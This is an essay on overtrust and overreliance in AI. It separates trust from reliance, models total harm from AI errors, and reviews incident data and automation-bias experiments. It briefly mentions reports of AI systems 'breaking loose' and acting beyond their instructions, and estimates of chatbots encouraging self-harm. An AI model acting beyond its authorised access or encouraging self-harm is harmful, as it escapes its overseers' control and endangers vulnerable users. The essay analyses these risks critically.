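# Overtrust as the link between AI errors and real harm

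## The warning that unreliable machines are dangerous, and the terms it needs

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that an AI system is more reliable than it is for the task at hand. Engineers and psychologists were studying the same mistake in pilots and plant operators decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Overtrust now bears on a public argument about AI risk. Many of the best-known warnings concern systems that might become too capable for people to control. Some critics think this worry is misplaced and that the danger comes from machines that get things wrong.

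A wrong answer does little damage until somebody acts on it, for example by taking a drug, filing a brief or refusing a loan. The critics' argument therefore needs a claim about people as well as machines, but most critics focus on the machines.

### The warning

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made the argument carefully in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and rejects the idea of a single scale, like IQ, on which machines are approaching the human level and will then pass it. AI systems, he says, are superb in one small area and useless elsewhere. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not move the pieces on a physical board.

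Bundy wrote that many people "ascribe too much intelligence to narrowly focused AI systems". A person who plays the board game Go at world level is probably bright in other ways, so people assume the same of a program that wins at Go and expect it to work outside its area. His example of the danger is a medical diagnosis system that recommends the wrong treatment because a patient has a disease outside the system's range. Bundy grants that all software has bugs and limited expertise, but he thinks AI is different because people have unrealistic expectations of how far its expertise extends.

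Bundy's argument therefore depends mostly on a human error, overestimating machines, which he supports with the analogy to Go players and one substantial historical case. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system of satellites and lasers that would destroy Soviet missiles within seconds of launch, too fast for any person to intervene. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had already reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese. The case shows planners overestimating a machine, but it also contains a counterexample, because people were in the loop during the earlier false alarms and did not retaliate. People defer to faulty machines only some of the time, and we can't learn how often from an analogy with Go players.

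Part of Bundy's premise is also out of date. He expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, but a single chatbot can now write software, summarise a contract and discuss a diagnosis. People can still make the inference he worried about. Someone who has watched a chatbot write a good program may well assume that it knows the local tax rules, and its breadth perhaps makes its gaps harder to guess. The name "artificial intelligence" may also mislead people. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that the label covers unrelated technologies, from protein-structure prediction to chess programs, and that grouping them suggests a single technology that can do all these things.

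Other critics focus more bluntly on the human error. The economist Gary Smith writes in *Computers’ Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous*, published by Mind Matters, that the real danger is "that we think computers are smarter than us". The technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker makes a similar point in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026), where he writes that AI's fundamental problems are "compounded by the trust we place in its capabilities".

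### The assumption about people

These claims are about how people behave, but there is little behavioral evidence for them. Smith's main evidence is a demonstration with made-up data. He generated random spending figures in 100 categories for 1,000 imaginary people, half of whom had supposedly had heart attacks. By chance, the healthy half "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. Smith argues that a computer would treat that pattern as meaningful, while a person would scoff at it.

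This story illustrates well how software goes wrong. If anything, it suggests that people don't overtrust software, since the person in it catches the error. Smith replies that nobody gets the chance to scoff when the algorithm is a black box. He gives one real case of a business acting on a pattern of this kind. A company tried several web page colours across nearly 100 countries, concluded that British customers preferred teal to blue, made the change and saw sales fall.

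Other writers also rely on anecdotes. In *Artificial intelligence*, Loukides (2014) worried about users who expect a machine to answer like an oracle, and cited drivers who had followed satellite navigation off cliffs. Richard Porter, in a 2026 opinion piece for Blaze Media, asserts that people tend to trust machines more than they trust other people. His example is tennis players' faith in electronic line calls, but he then weakens his claim considerably by adding that errors have shaken that faith and that most people remain sceptical of AI on complex tasks.

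Stories like these show that overtrust can turn an error into harm, but not how often it does, because a driver who sees the cliff in time and turns around rarely makes the news. Knowing how common this is would also require the cases in which people caught the mistake.

A few critics do name overtrust as the step between AI errors and harm. In *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence* (2026), the futurist Roger Spitz lists "over-trust and overreliance" among the features of what he calls superstupidity, though he leaves the point partly as a question, asking whether we have come to rely too much on complex systems that can fail. *Slopworld 2035*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a property developer who is charmed by a friendly design chatbot and uses it to plan an apartment complex without an architect. The story makes the human decision easy to see, but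 it isn't evidence of how many real developers would do the same.

Some versions of the warning don't depend on anyone believing the machine. Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, blames people who are "too lazy, dumb or hurried" to check what a bot has done. Someone in a hurry may send on an answer without particularly trusting it. The investor Evan Zimmerman, in a guest post for VentureBeat, is mainly concerned with organisations that deploy "dumb AI" before it is ready. A hospital patient or job applicant affected by such a system has usually made no judgement about it.

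Higdon (2026), in *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart — It’s That It’s Stupid*, applies the slogan to recent reports of AI systems "breaking loose", which he takes as evidence that the systems are not intelligent enough to follow basic instructions. A system that can act on files or networks by itself can do damage before anyone has read or believed its output. The human step then comes earlier, when someone gives the system that access, and that person may think it more dependable than it is.

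### Why a chatbot's errors look like its correct answers

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. Developers set these values by running the model over an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the values to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions, so that it responds usefully to questions. To reply, the program selects a likely fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

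A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. Grammar, tone and the usual structure of an expert answer recur across millions of documents, so the model reproduces them reliably, but a particular date or court case may have appeared in the training text once or never. When the fact is missing, the most probable continuation can still be a well-formed sentence with a detail that looks like a fact. Developers call the result a hallucination. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also co-founded an AI company, calls such systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). He argues that their makers optimise for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth.

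Porter describes a business school professor he knows who asked ChatGPT for investment advice. It recommended a fund and gave a detailed account of the fund's returns, risks and assets, but the fund did not exist. Nothing in the smooth prose revealed this. The professor discovered the error when he tried to invest, so he lost some time but no money. If ChatGPT had recommended a real fund and misstated its returns, the purchase would have gone through.

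How often chatbots err depends heavily on the system, the date and the question. Stokel-Walker cites a 2025 BBC study that found significant errors in more than half of leading chatbots' answers about the news. The study also found that about one in eight of the quotations they credited to BBC articles were altered or made up. Developers have since released many better models, and they commonly have the program retrieve relevant documents and base its answer on them. Axios reports that this has improved accuracy, but not to 100%. The warning requires only that some answers are wrong and that a reader can't pick them out by how they sound. Smith makes a stronger claim than the warning needs when he says, in the interview *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble* from Pomona College, that language models cannot tell truth from falsehood. Better accuracy may even make the remaining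 errors harder to catch, if it leads people to stop checking.

### Trust, reliance and their excesses

In most of these warnings, "trust" means both what people think of a machine and what they do with it. Automation researchers have distinguished between the two for decades, and the evidence is very hard to interpret without that distinction.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on automated systems, gives the standard definition of trust. It defines trust as the attitude of expecting an agent, which may be a machine, to help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together is in such a situation, because they can't be sure the answer is right and could be harmed if it is wrong. Asking for a limerick takes hardly any trust, since nothing is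 at stake.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing the system a decision. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not determine it, since workload and people's confidence in their own abilities also affect what they do. Two invented cases show how much trust and reliance can differ.

An insurance clerk thinks her company's claim-scoring software is poor. Her manager expects forty decisions a day and asks for a written justification whenever she departs from the score, so she follows it nearly every time. She relies on the system even though she distrusts it. A pharmacist trusts a chatbot and asks it about doses every day, but he doesn't rely on it, because he looks up each dose in a reference book before dispensing anything and acts on what the book says.

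If both systems produce a bad answer, the clerk will pass hers on, but the pharmacist will stop his. A survey of how much they trust their systems would have led us to expect the opposite. A campaign to make people more suspicious of AI wouldn't help the clerk, because she is already suspicious.

*Overtrust*, as defined at the start, is a mistaken belief, and it is always relative to a task. The same opinion of a chatbot might be accurate for translating a menu and far too generous for calculating a dose. *Overreliance* is relying on a system more than the available evidence warrants, and *underreliance* is relying on it less, as when a doctor ignores a well-tested warning system and misses a condition it had flagged. A person can overtrust a system without overrelying on it, as the pharmacist could for years with his chatbot, or overrely without overtrusting, as the clerk does.

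The words "available evidence" matter too. If a system has answered the last thousand similar questions correctly and there is no sign that this one is different, a person who accepts its wrong answer has been unlucky and may not have been unreasonable. In many experiments, researchers can't judge whether each participant's trust was reasonable, so they simply count any acceptance of wrong output as overreliance and any rejection of correct output as underreliance.

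*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) sorts the failures by who is responsible for them and names them misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance by the operator, which can show up as poor monitoring or as automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for other evidence. Disuse is the operator's neglect of automation that would have helped, and a typical cause is an alarm with so many false positives that operators switch it off. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it.

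These terms show that critics who sound alike disagree about whose behaviour is the problem. Smith, Loukides and Orsi mostly describe misuse. Zimmerman's complaint is closer to abuse, and one of his examples shows how abuse can make people rely on software whether or not they trust it. After hackers attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, its chief executive said the company could not switch to manual operation because the people who used to run the pipeline by hand had retired or died.

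## How a machine's error becomes harm, premise by premise

We can write the warning about unreliable AI as a short argument:

1. The system produces a wrong output.
2. The output guides an action.
3. Nobody catches the error in time.
4. The action is costly.

So the error causes harm.

Most of the critics' evidence concerns the first premise, but the argument depends on all four. If the second is false, the error does no harm. The pharmacist in the previous section, who asks a chatbot about doses but acts on his reference book, could get a wrong answer every day without hurting anybody.

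The third premise is separate because someone may still stop an action that a wrong output has set in motion. The false alarms that Bundy describes could have started a nuclear war, but people stopped them from leading to retaliation. The professor whose chatbot recommended a non-existent fund wasn't sceptical enough to catch the error before deciding to buy, but he caught it before sending any money. If he had already sent money to a fraudster using the fund's name, he would have found out too late.

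A colleague, an auditor or testing software can catch a mistake that the user misses, so a user's overtrust isn't enough to produce harm. Overtrust isn't always necessary either, because people also miss errors when they lack the time or skill to look for them.

The first premise still holds for the best models, although they now make few errors on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and a stricter score credits a model with a family only if it gets every variant right on repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 86% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to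 92.4%.

We shouldn't read either number as an error rate for ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it favours questions that models find hard. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People who type in simple factual questions may well see fewer errors, but other tasks produce many more. *CIVI* (2026) tested AI search agents on questions about civic information. On the 150 questions that human participants also answered, the people scored 93% and the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77%.

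The single-try figure is relevant for someone asking one question, but it matters less when software feeds each result into the next step. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If each step is 97% accurate, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is just under half.

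### A model of total harm

The four premises translate into a simple product:

H = N × e × a × s

H is total harm and N is the number of times people use the system. The error rate, e, is the share of uses that produce a wrong output. The factor a is the share of those errors that someone acts on without anyone catching them in time, so it combines the second and third premises. The last factor, s, is the average harm from each of these uncaught errors. If any of the four factors is zero, H is zero.

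Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time. They use it 1,000 times and act on 30% of the wrong answers, which makes 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60 harmful errors. The company then buys a better chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time. The staff like it, use it 10,000 times and act on 80% of its wrong answers, which makes 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 400 harmful errors. The share of uses that end in a harmful error falls from 6% to 4%, but the number of harmful errors grows more than sixfold.

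To state the condition generally, write h = e × a × s for the expected harm per use, so that H = N × h. Using 1 for the earlier period and 2 for the later one, harm per use falls while total harm rises whenever

N₂/N₁ > h₁/h₂ > 1

Use has to grow by a larger factor than harm per use shrinks. In the example, harm per use shrinks by a factor of 1.5 if the average cost stays the same, so growth to anything above 1,500 uses would have been enough.

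The staff's growing deference explains only part of the increase. If they had kept acting on only 30% of the wrong answers, the better chatbot would still have caused 150 harmful errors, more than twice as many as the old one. Their growing deference added the other 250. A rising total of harmful errors is therefore weak evidence that people have become more trusting.

Deference can also increase harm only so far, because a cannot exceed 100%. Even if the staff had acted on every wrong answer from the better chatbot, only 5% of uses would have ended in a harmful error, compared with 6% before. For the average harm per use to rise, each error would also have to do more harm on average. That could easily happen, since people who get good results from a system may start to bring it more serious questions. If the average harm per error doubled in the example, harm per use would be a third higher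 than with the mediocre chatbot.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a public agency that reviews applications. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

One rough real-world estimate of such a change comes from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. So the rate of bad replies fell from 60% to about a third, while their number rose by about two thirds.

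These figures are shaky. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT to all chatbots, and when they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, the pattern of more exposure with less harm per exposure had a probability of only 59%. They also estimated the number of bad replies (N × e in the model), not injuries, so we still don't know how many people acted on those replies or what happened to those who did.

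### Why people may act on more errors as a system improves

In the example, the staff went from acting on 30% of the chatbot's wrong answers to acting on 80%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model of a worker who checks AI drafts to show that a person with perfectly accurate beliefs could change in the same direction. The increase alone therefore doesn't prove that the staff came to overtrust the chatbot.

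A draft contains an error with probability e. The worker checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, it takes κ minutes on average to find, and the chance of still having missed it after V minutes is exp(−V/κ). An error the worker finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that slips through costs c minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it saves more than a minute in expectation. The expected saving from the next minute is

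e × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ

A worker who wants to minimise total time stops when this equals 1, which is when

e × exp(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The left side is the share of all drafts that contain an undetected error, and the right side doesn't include e. So the worker lets errors through at the same rate however good the AI is, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the effort.

In Lijo's illustration, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and letting one through loses 600. The worker then lets through an error in 0.85% of drafts. That is about 4% of the AI's errors if it errs in 20% of drafts, and 17% if it errs in 5%. Once the error rate drops below 0.85%, the worker sensibly stops checking and lets every error through. The share of errors acted on therefore rises from about 4% to 100% as the AI improves, even though the worker never believes anything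 false.

In the model, a worker who overtrusts the AI, believing it errs a tenth as often as it does, checks too little. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, he still does some checking, but he lets through ten times as many errors as he would if he knew the true rate. He appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but once the extra errors are counted, he loses 33.5 minutes. A manager who measures only speed would rate him above a worker who checks enough.

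This result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about how people search for errors. Lijo's one experiment used an AI reviewer in place of a person. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. That fits the prediction, but it isn't evidence about human workers.

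An organisation can also hold accurate beliefs today and still be vulnerable to errors later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) presents another theoretical model, in which an organisation with a better automatic checker has less reason to invest in human expertise. The better checker lowers the organisation's expected costs, but if it stops working, the staff may catch fewer errors than they would have before.

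### Four cases of harm without overtrust

To tell whether overtrust caused a particular harm, we can ask whether the person who relied on the system would have acted differently if they had known its true error rate for the task. If they would have done the same thing, overtrust did not cause the harm. Four kinds of cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that overtrust links AI errors to harm.

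Some systems are fully automated, so nobody reads their output before it takes effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that plan and take consequential actions "with limited or no human oversight". Such a system has no user to defer to it, and nearly all of its errors take effect unless something outside the system stops them. Bundy's example is the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. He blames it on very fast trading programs competing with one another.

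Whoever put the system in charge still relied on it. That decision may rest on overtrust, as Bundy thinks the missile-defence plan did. But people can evidently help to build a system they don't believe in. Bundy recalls that British defence scientists working on the project admitted to him and his colleagues that they shared the critics' analysis.

People can still correct errors in a fully automated system after it has acted. In the university course that *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes, an AI examiner questioned 247 students about their programs and graded them. Staff did not review the grades before they were recorded, but students could appeal to the teaching assistants, who then read the transcript and the code. Thirteen of the 23 appeals came from a single recurring error, which the staff corrected for every affected student. Correcting errors afterwards works for grades because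 staff can change a grade a week later, but it would be useless for a missile strike, which can't be undone. Appeals also find only the errors that somebody wants to report, and a student with an undeservedly high mark has little reason to appeal.

A company can understand exactly how often its software fails and use it anyway. Lijo gives the calculation such a company would make. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes but adds three errors, so it saves time overall if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A manager who has done this calculation correctly does not overtrust the tool, but the three errors still happen.

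Knowing about errors does make some firms more cautious. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. But a firm has less reason to prevent errors when others bear the consequences. In Lijo's checking model, if an error wastes 600 minutes in all but the firm loses only 60 of them and its customers lose the rest, the firm's best policy is to let through errors in up to 10% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Better information about the AI wouldn't change that policy. A later section covers the institutional motives for relying on AI.

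A person who cannot contest a decision can be harmed by a machine's error even if she distrusts the machine. Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant because its software confused her with somebody else. The bank's reliance on the software is enough to cause the harm, whether or not the bank also overtrusts it. An appeal would matter a lot, because she may be the only person who knows that the record is wrong, and without an appeal the bank has no easy way to find out.

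**A system more accurate than its user.** Suppose a person answers a type of question correctly 80% of the time, a system answers it correctly 95% of the time, and the person can't tell which of the system's answers are wrong. If she always follows the system, she makes 5 errors per hundred questions instead of 20. She acts on all 5 of the system's errors, so a is 100%, and some of them may hurt her. Yet she has judged the system accurately and is better off following it. The formula for H leaves out this benefit because it counts only the harm from the system's errors. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract the harm that using AI avoids.

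It can be hard to know whether one is in this position. If the participants in *CIVI* had adopted the strongest model's answers, their errors would have risen from 7 to 23 per hundred. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 of an AI's drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%. Hardly any users have done a check like this for the tasks they care about, so a person who is right to follow a better system is often right partly by luck.

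In all four cases, someone relies on the system, either the user or whoever gave it its role. None of the cases requires overtrust, though it may be present in the first three. Overtrust is necessary only when knowing the true error rate would have changed what somebody did, as with a doctor who accepts a diagnosis because she doesn't realise that the disease is outside the system's range. The critics' argument therefore needs a premise about reliance, and overtrust is one of several possible reasons for relying on a system. The distinction matters because honest information about error rates can prevent the doctor's mistake but won't help the loan applicant or the firm's customers.

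### Overreliance in the AI Incident Database

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct attempt to count how often real harms involve this kind of reliance. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI that draws mostly on news reports. Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) classified 1,339 incidents by whether they involved overreliance, based on each incident's title and description. The paper counts only the incidents that all three models classified as overreliance, which came to 147, or 11%.

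Their definition is broad, so the 11% measures something closer to unchecked reliance than to overtrust. It covers any case in which people relied on an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". The instructions to the models mention people who trusted AI too much, but they also include organisations that let AI alone make decisions that needed human judgement. They exclude scams, deepfakes and purely technical failures. The insurance clerk from the previous section, who follows a score she distrusts because she has forty decisions to make, would probably count, as would some cases of full automation.

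The labels are also rough. One of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78 of them. The researcher confirmed 70% of the incidents the models had labelled as overreliance. According to the paper, the models had labelled half of this sample as overreliance, but its results table puts that share at 37%, so something in the description is wrong.

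These numbers imply that the researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 sampled incidents that the models had labelled negative. If that rate held for all the incidents labelled negative, the models would have missed about 200 cases. Allowing for false positives as well, the true share would be around 23%, about double the reported 11%. The sample is small and the sampling method is unclear, so I wouldn't rely much on 23% either. But 11% is probably an undercount by the researchers' own definition, because the models' agreement rule was strict.

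Ibrahim and colleagues also plotted the yearly figures from 2015 to 2025. They report that the number of overreliance incidents has grown as AI has spread, and that these incidents have made up "a sustained share" of the total. We can learn little from the growing number because, under the model of harm, more use produces more incidents even if people become more careful.

The steady share is more informative only if the biases in reporting stayed the same over time, and they may not have. If they did, anything that inflates all incidents equally would cancel out, as Mengesha and colleagues argue about trends in general. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of reported incidents reach the database, and that almost all of those come from English-language media. Events also become less surprising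 as they recur. A lawyer who cited invented cases was international news in 2023, but later cases like it may go unreported. If so, the recorded share could stay flat while the real one rose.

Some kinds of overreliance rarely make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that incident records favour acute and legally visible events over harm that builds up slowly. A judge who discovers a fake citation creates a public document, but someone who follows mediocre financial advice from a chatbot for three years may never learn that it cost her money. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

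A single entry can also dominate a count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for their study of chatbots and self-harm, they found two matching incidents in 2024, with one person harmed in each. For 2025 they found twelve, but the estimated harms rose to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues' own estimate, which counts conversations instead of news reports, rose by a factor of 1.7.

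Even a complete database of harms would leave out the errors that people caught. It could show how often unchecked reliance played a part once something had gone wrong, but not how often people act on a wrong answer when they get one (a in the model). Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of overreliance on language models is thin and that the known harms are often isolated cases. They put this down partly to a lack of good ways to measure overreliance. That is a fair reason not to conclude that the problem is small, but its size remains unknown. To estimate a, researchers have to know about every error a person saw, including those that caused no harm, and the simplest way to do that is to plant the errors.

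## Automation bias and complacency: why people stop checking

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA planted errors in simulated cockpits to learn why people missed things that their working instruments plainly showed. People often use the two central terms in this research, automation bias and complacency, as if they meant the same thing.

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures call for. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring it, gives three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. For example, a plant operator might not glance at the gauges for an hour because the controller has always worked. *Automation bias* means using an automated cue in place of other evidence when making a decision, as when a doctor reads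 "no fracture" on a screen and barely looks at the X-ray.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when someone relies on a chatbot's summary of a contract and never learns about a clause it left out. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a lawyer files a citation that a chatbot invented. Automation bias can lead to both kinds, while complacency mostly leads to omissions, so we can't tell from a missed problem alone which of the two caused it.

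### Planted errors in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

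Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

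The article's abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, as the average numbers of correct responses show (Skitka's figures imply some of these numbers without stating them):

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
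| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore caused about six errors that students would not otherwise have made and prevented about eleven. Whether it is worth using depends on which errors do more harm. Every event counted the same in the simulation, but in a real cockpit the problems that a warning system misses may well be the unusual and serious ones.

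The students' beliefs about the aid don't fit well with the idea that overtrust explains their mistakes. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but the students on average put both figures at about 82%. They still followed two thirds of its wrong instructions. Telling them the true error rate would have raised their opinion of the aid. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate an imperfect aid and rely on it anyway to save mental effort for other tasks.

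Beliefs still made some difference. Students who estimated a higher rate of bad instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44 (Skitka's text describes the opposite relation, but her table has the minus sign). Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with agreeing that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the task. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people into thinking the cure is training or a new procedure, which doesn't address every cause of these mistakes.

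Skitka's second experiment gives some support to that warning. She had 144 students fly the same simulation alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, although the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, so they could not give monitoring their full attention. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a detectable benefit. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions.

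### Divided attention and learned expectations

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine kept changing.

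People's monitoring seems to have weakened because the automation had become predictable. The comparison is between steady and changing automation, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so it doesn't prove that reliable machines make people careless. Other experiments do vary the level of reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes one in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

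Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a version in which monitoring was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was steady. So the participants were able to see the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer an aircraft.

Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey combined such findings into a single account in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both come from the way people distribute attention. A person begins with some readiness to leave the machine unchecked, which depends on temperament, attitudes to technology and the machine's record. When other tasks are pressing, the person attends more to the work that the machine isn't doing, and checks the raw evidence less often or looks at it without taking it in. Usually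 nothing goes wrong, because the machine is usually right. With each uneventful hour, checking seems less necessary and the person becomes readier to skip it. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect.

This account explains how someone can stop checking without deciding to. It also explains why Skitka's students could miss the aid's mistakes even though they knew it made them, since they still had to watch the joystick task.

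Seeing a machine fail does not always make people wary enough to check it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led 26 volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While each volunteer did paperwork, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. Outside the door, the robot now pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it go wrong.

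Although the sample is small, a result of thirteen out of thirteen gives 95% confidence that at least 79% of similar people would do the same in the same staged emergency. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023) describes a later study in which researchers set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed the robot's guidance.

It is much harder to say why people follow the robot. The researchers guess, in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, that it became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered: the volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or assumed they had to follow to complete the experiment. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, gives some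 support to the idea that they knew they were safe. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, he reports that participants rated the emergency low for realism and that few of them noticed the exit sign.

Following the robot in the main experiment wasn't clearly a mistake either, because there was an exit at the back. The result was more worrying in an extra trial, where the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Most people still failed to leave by the safe route they had come in by, though there were only six of them.

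The robot's record had far more influence on people in simulated emergencies. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes an online version in which 75% of participants followed a robot that offered to lead them out. The share fell to 60% if the robot had made an earlier mistake, to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to under 12% if both were true. Nobody knows whether real fires are more like the smoke-filled corridor or the online simulation. Either way, the robot experiments provide little evidence about complacency, which takes time to develop. They are better evidence that people under pressure will defer to a machine that seems to be in charge.

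### Why a better machine can get less checking

Suppose a clerk reviews 50 of an AI system's answers a day. If one answer in 20 is wrong, she will come across two or three errors a day, and each will remind her why she is checking. If one in 2,000 is wrong, an error will appear about every 40 working days, and all the answers she checks in between will be correct.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants and other process industries. She cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She adds that operators won't monitor a controller effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what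 they are.

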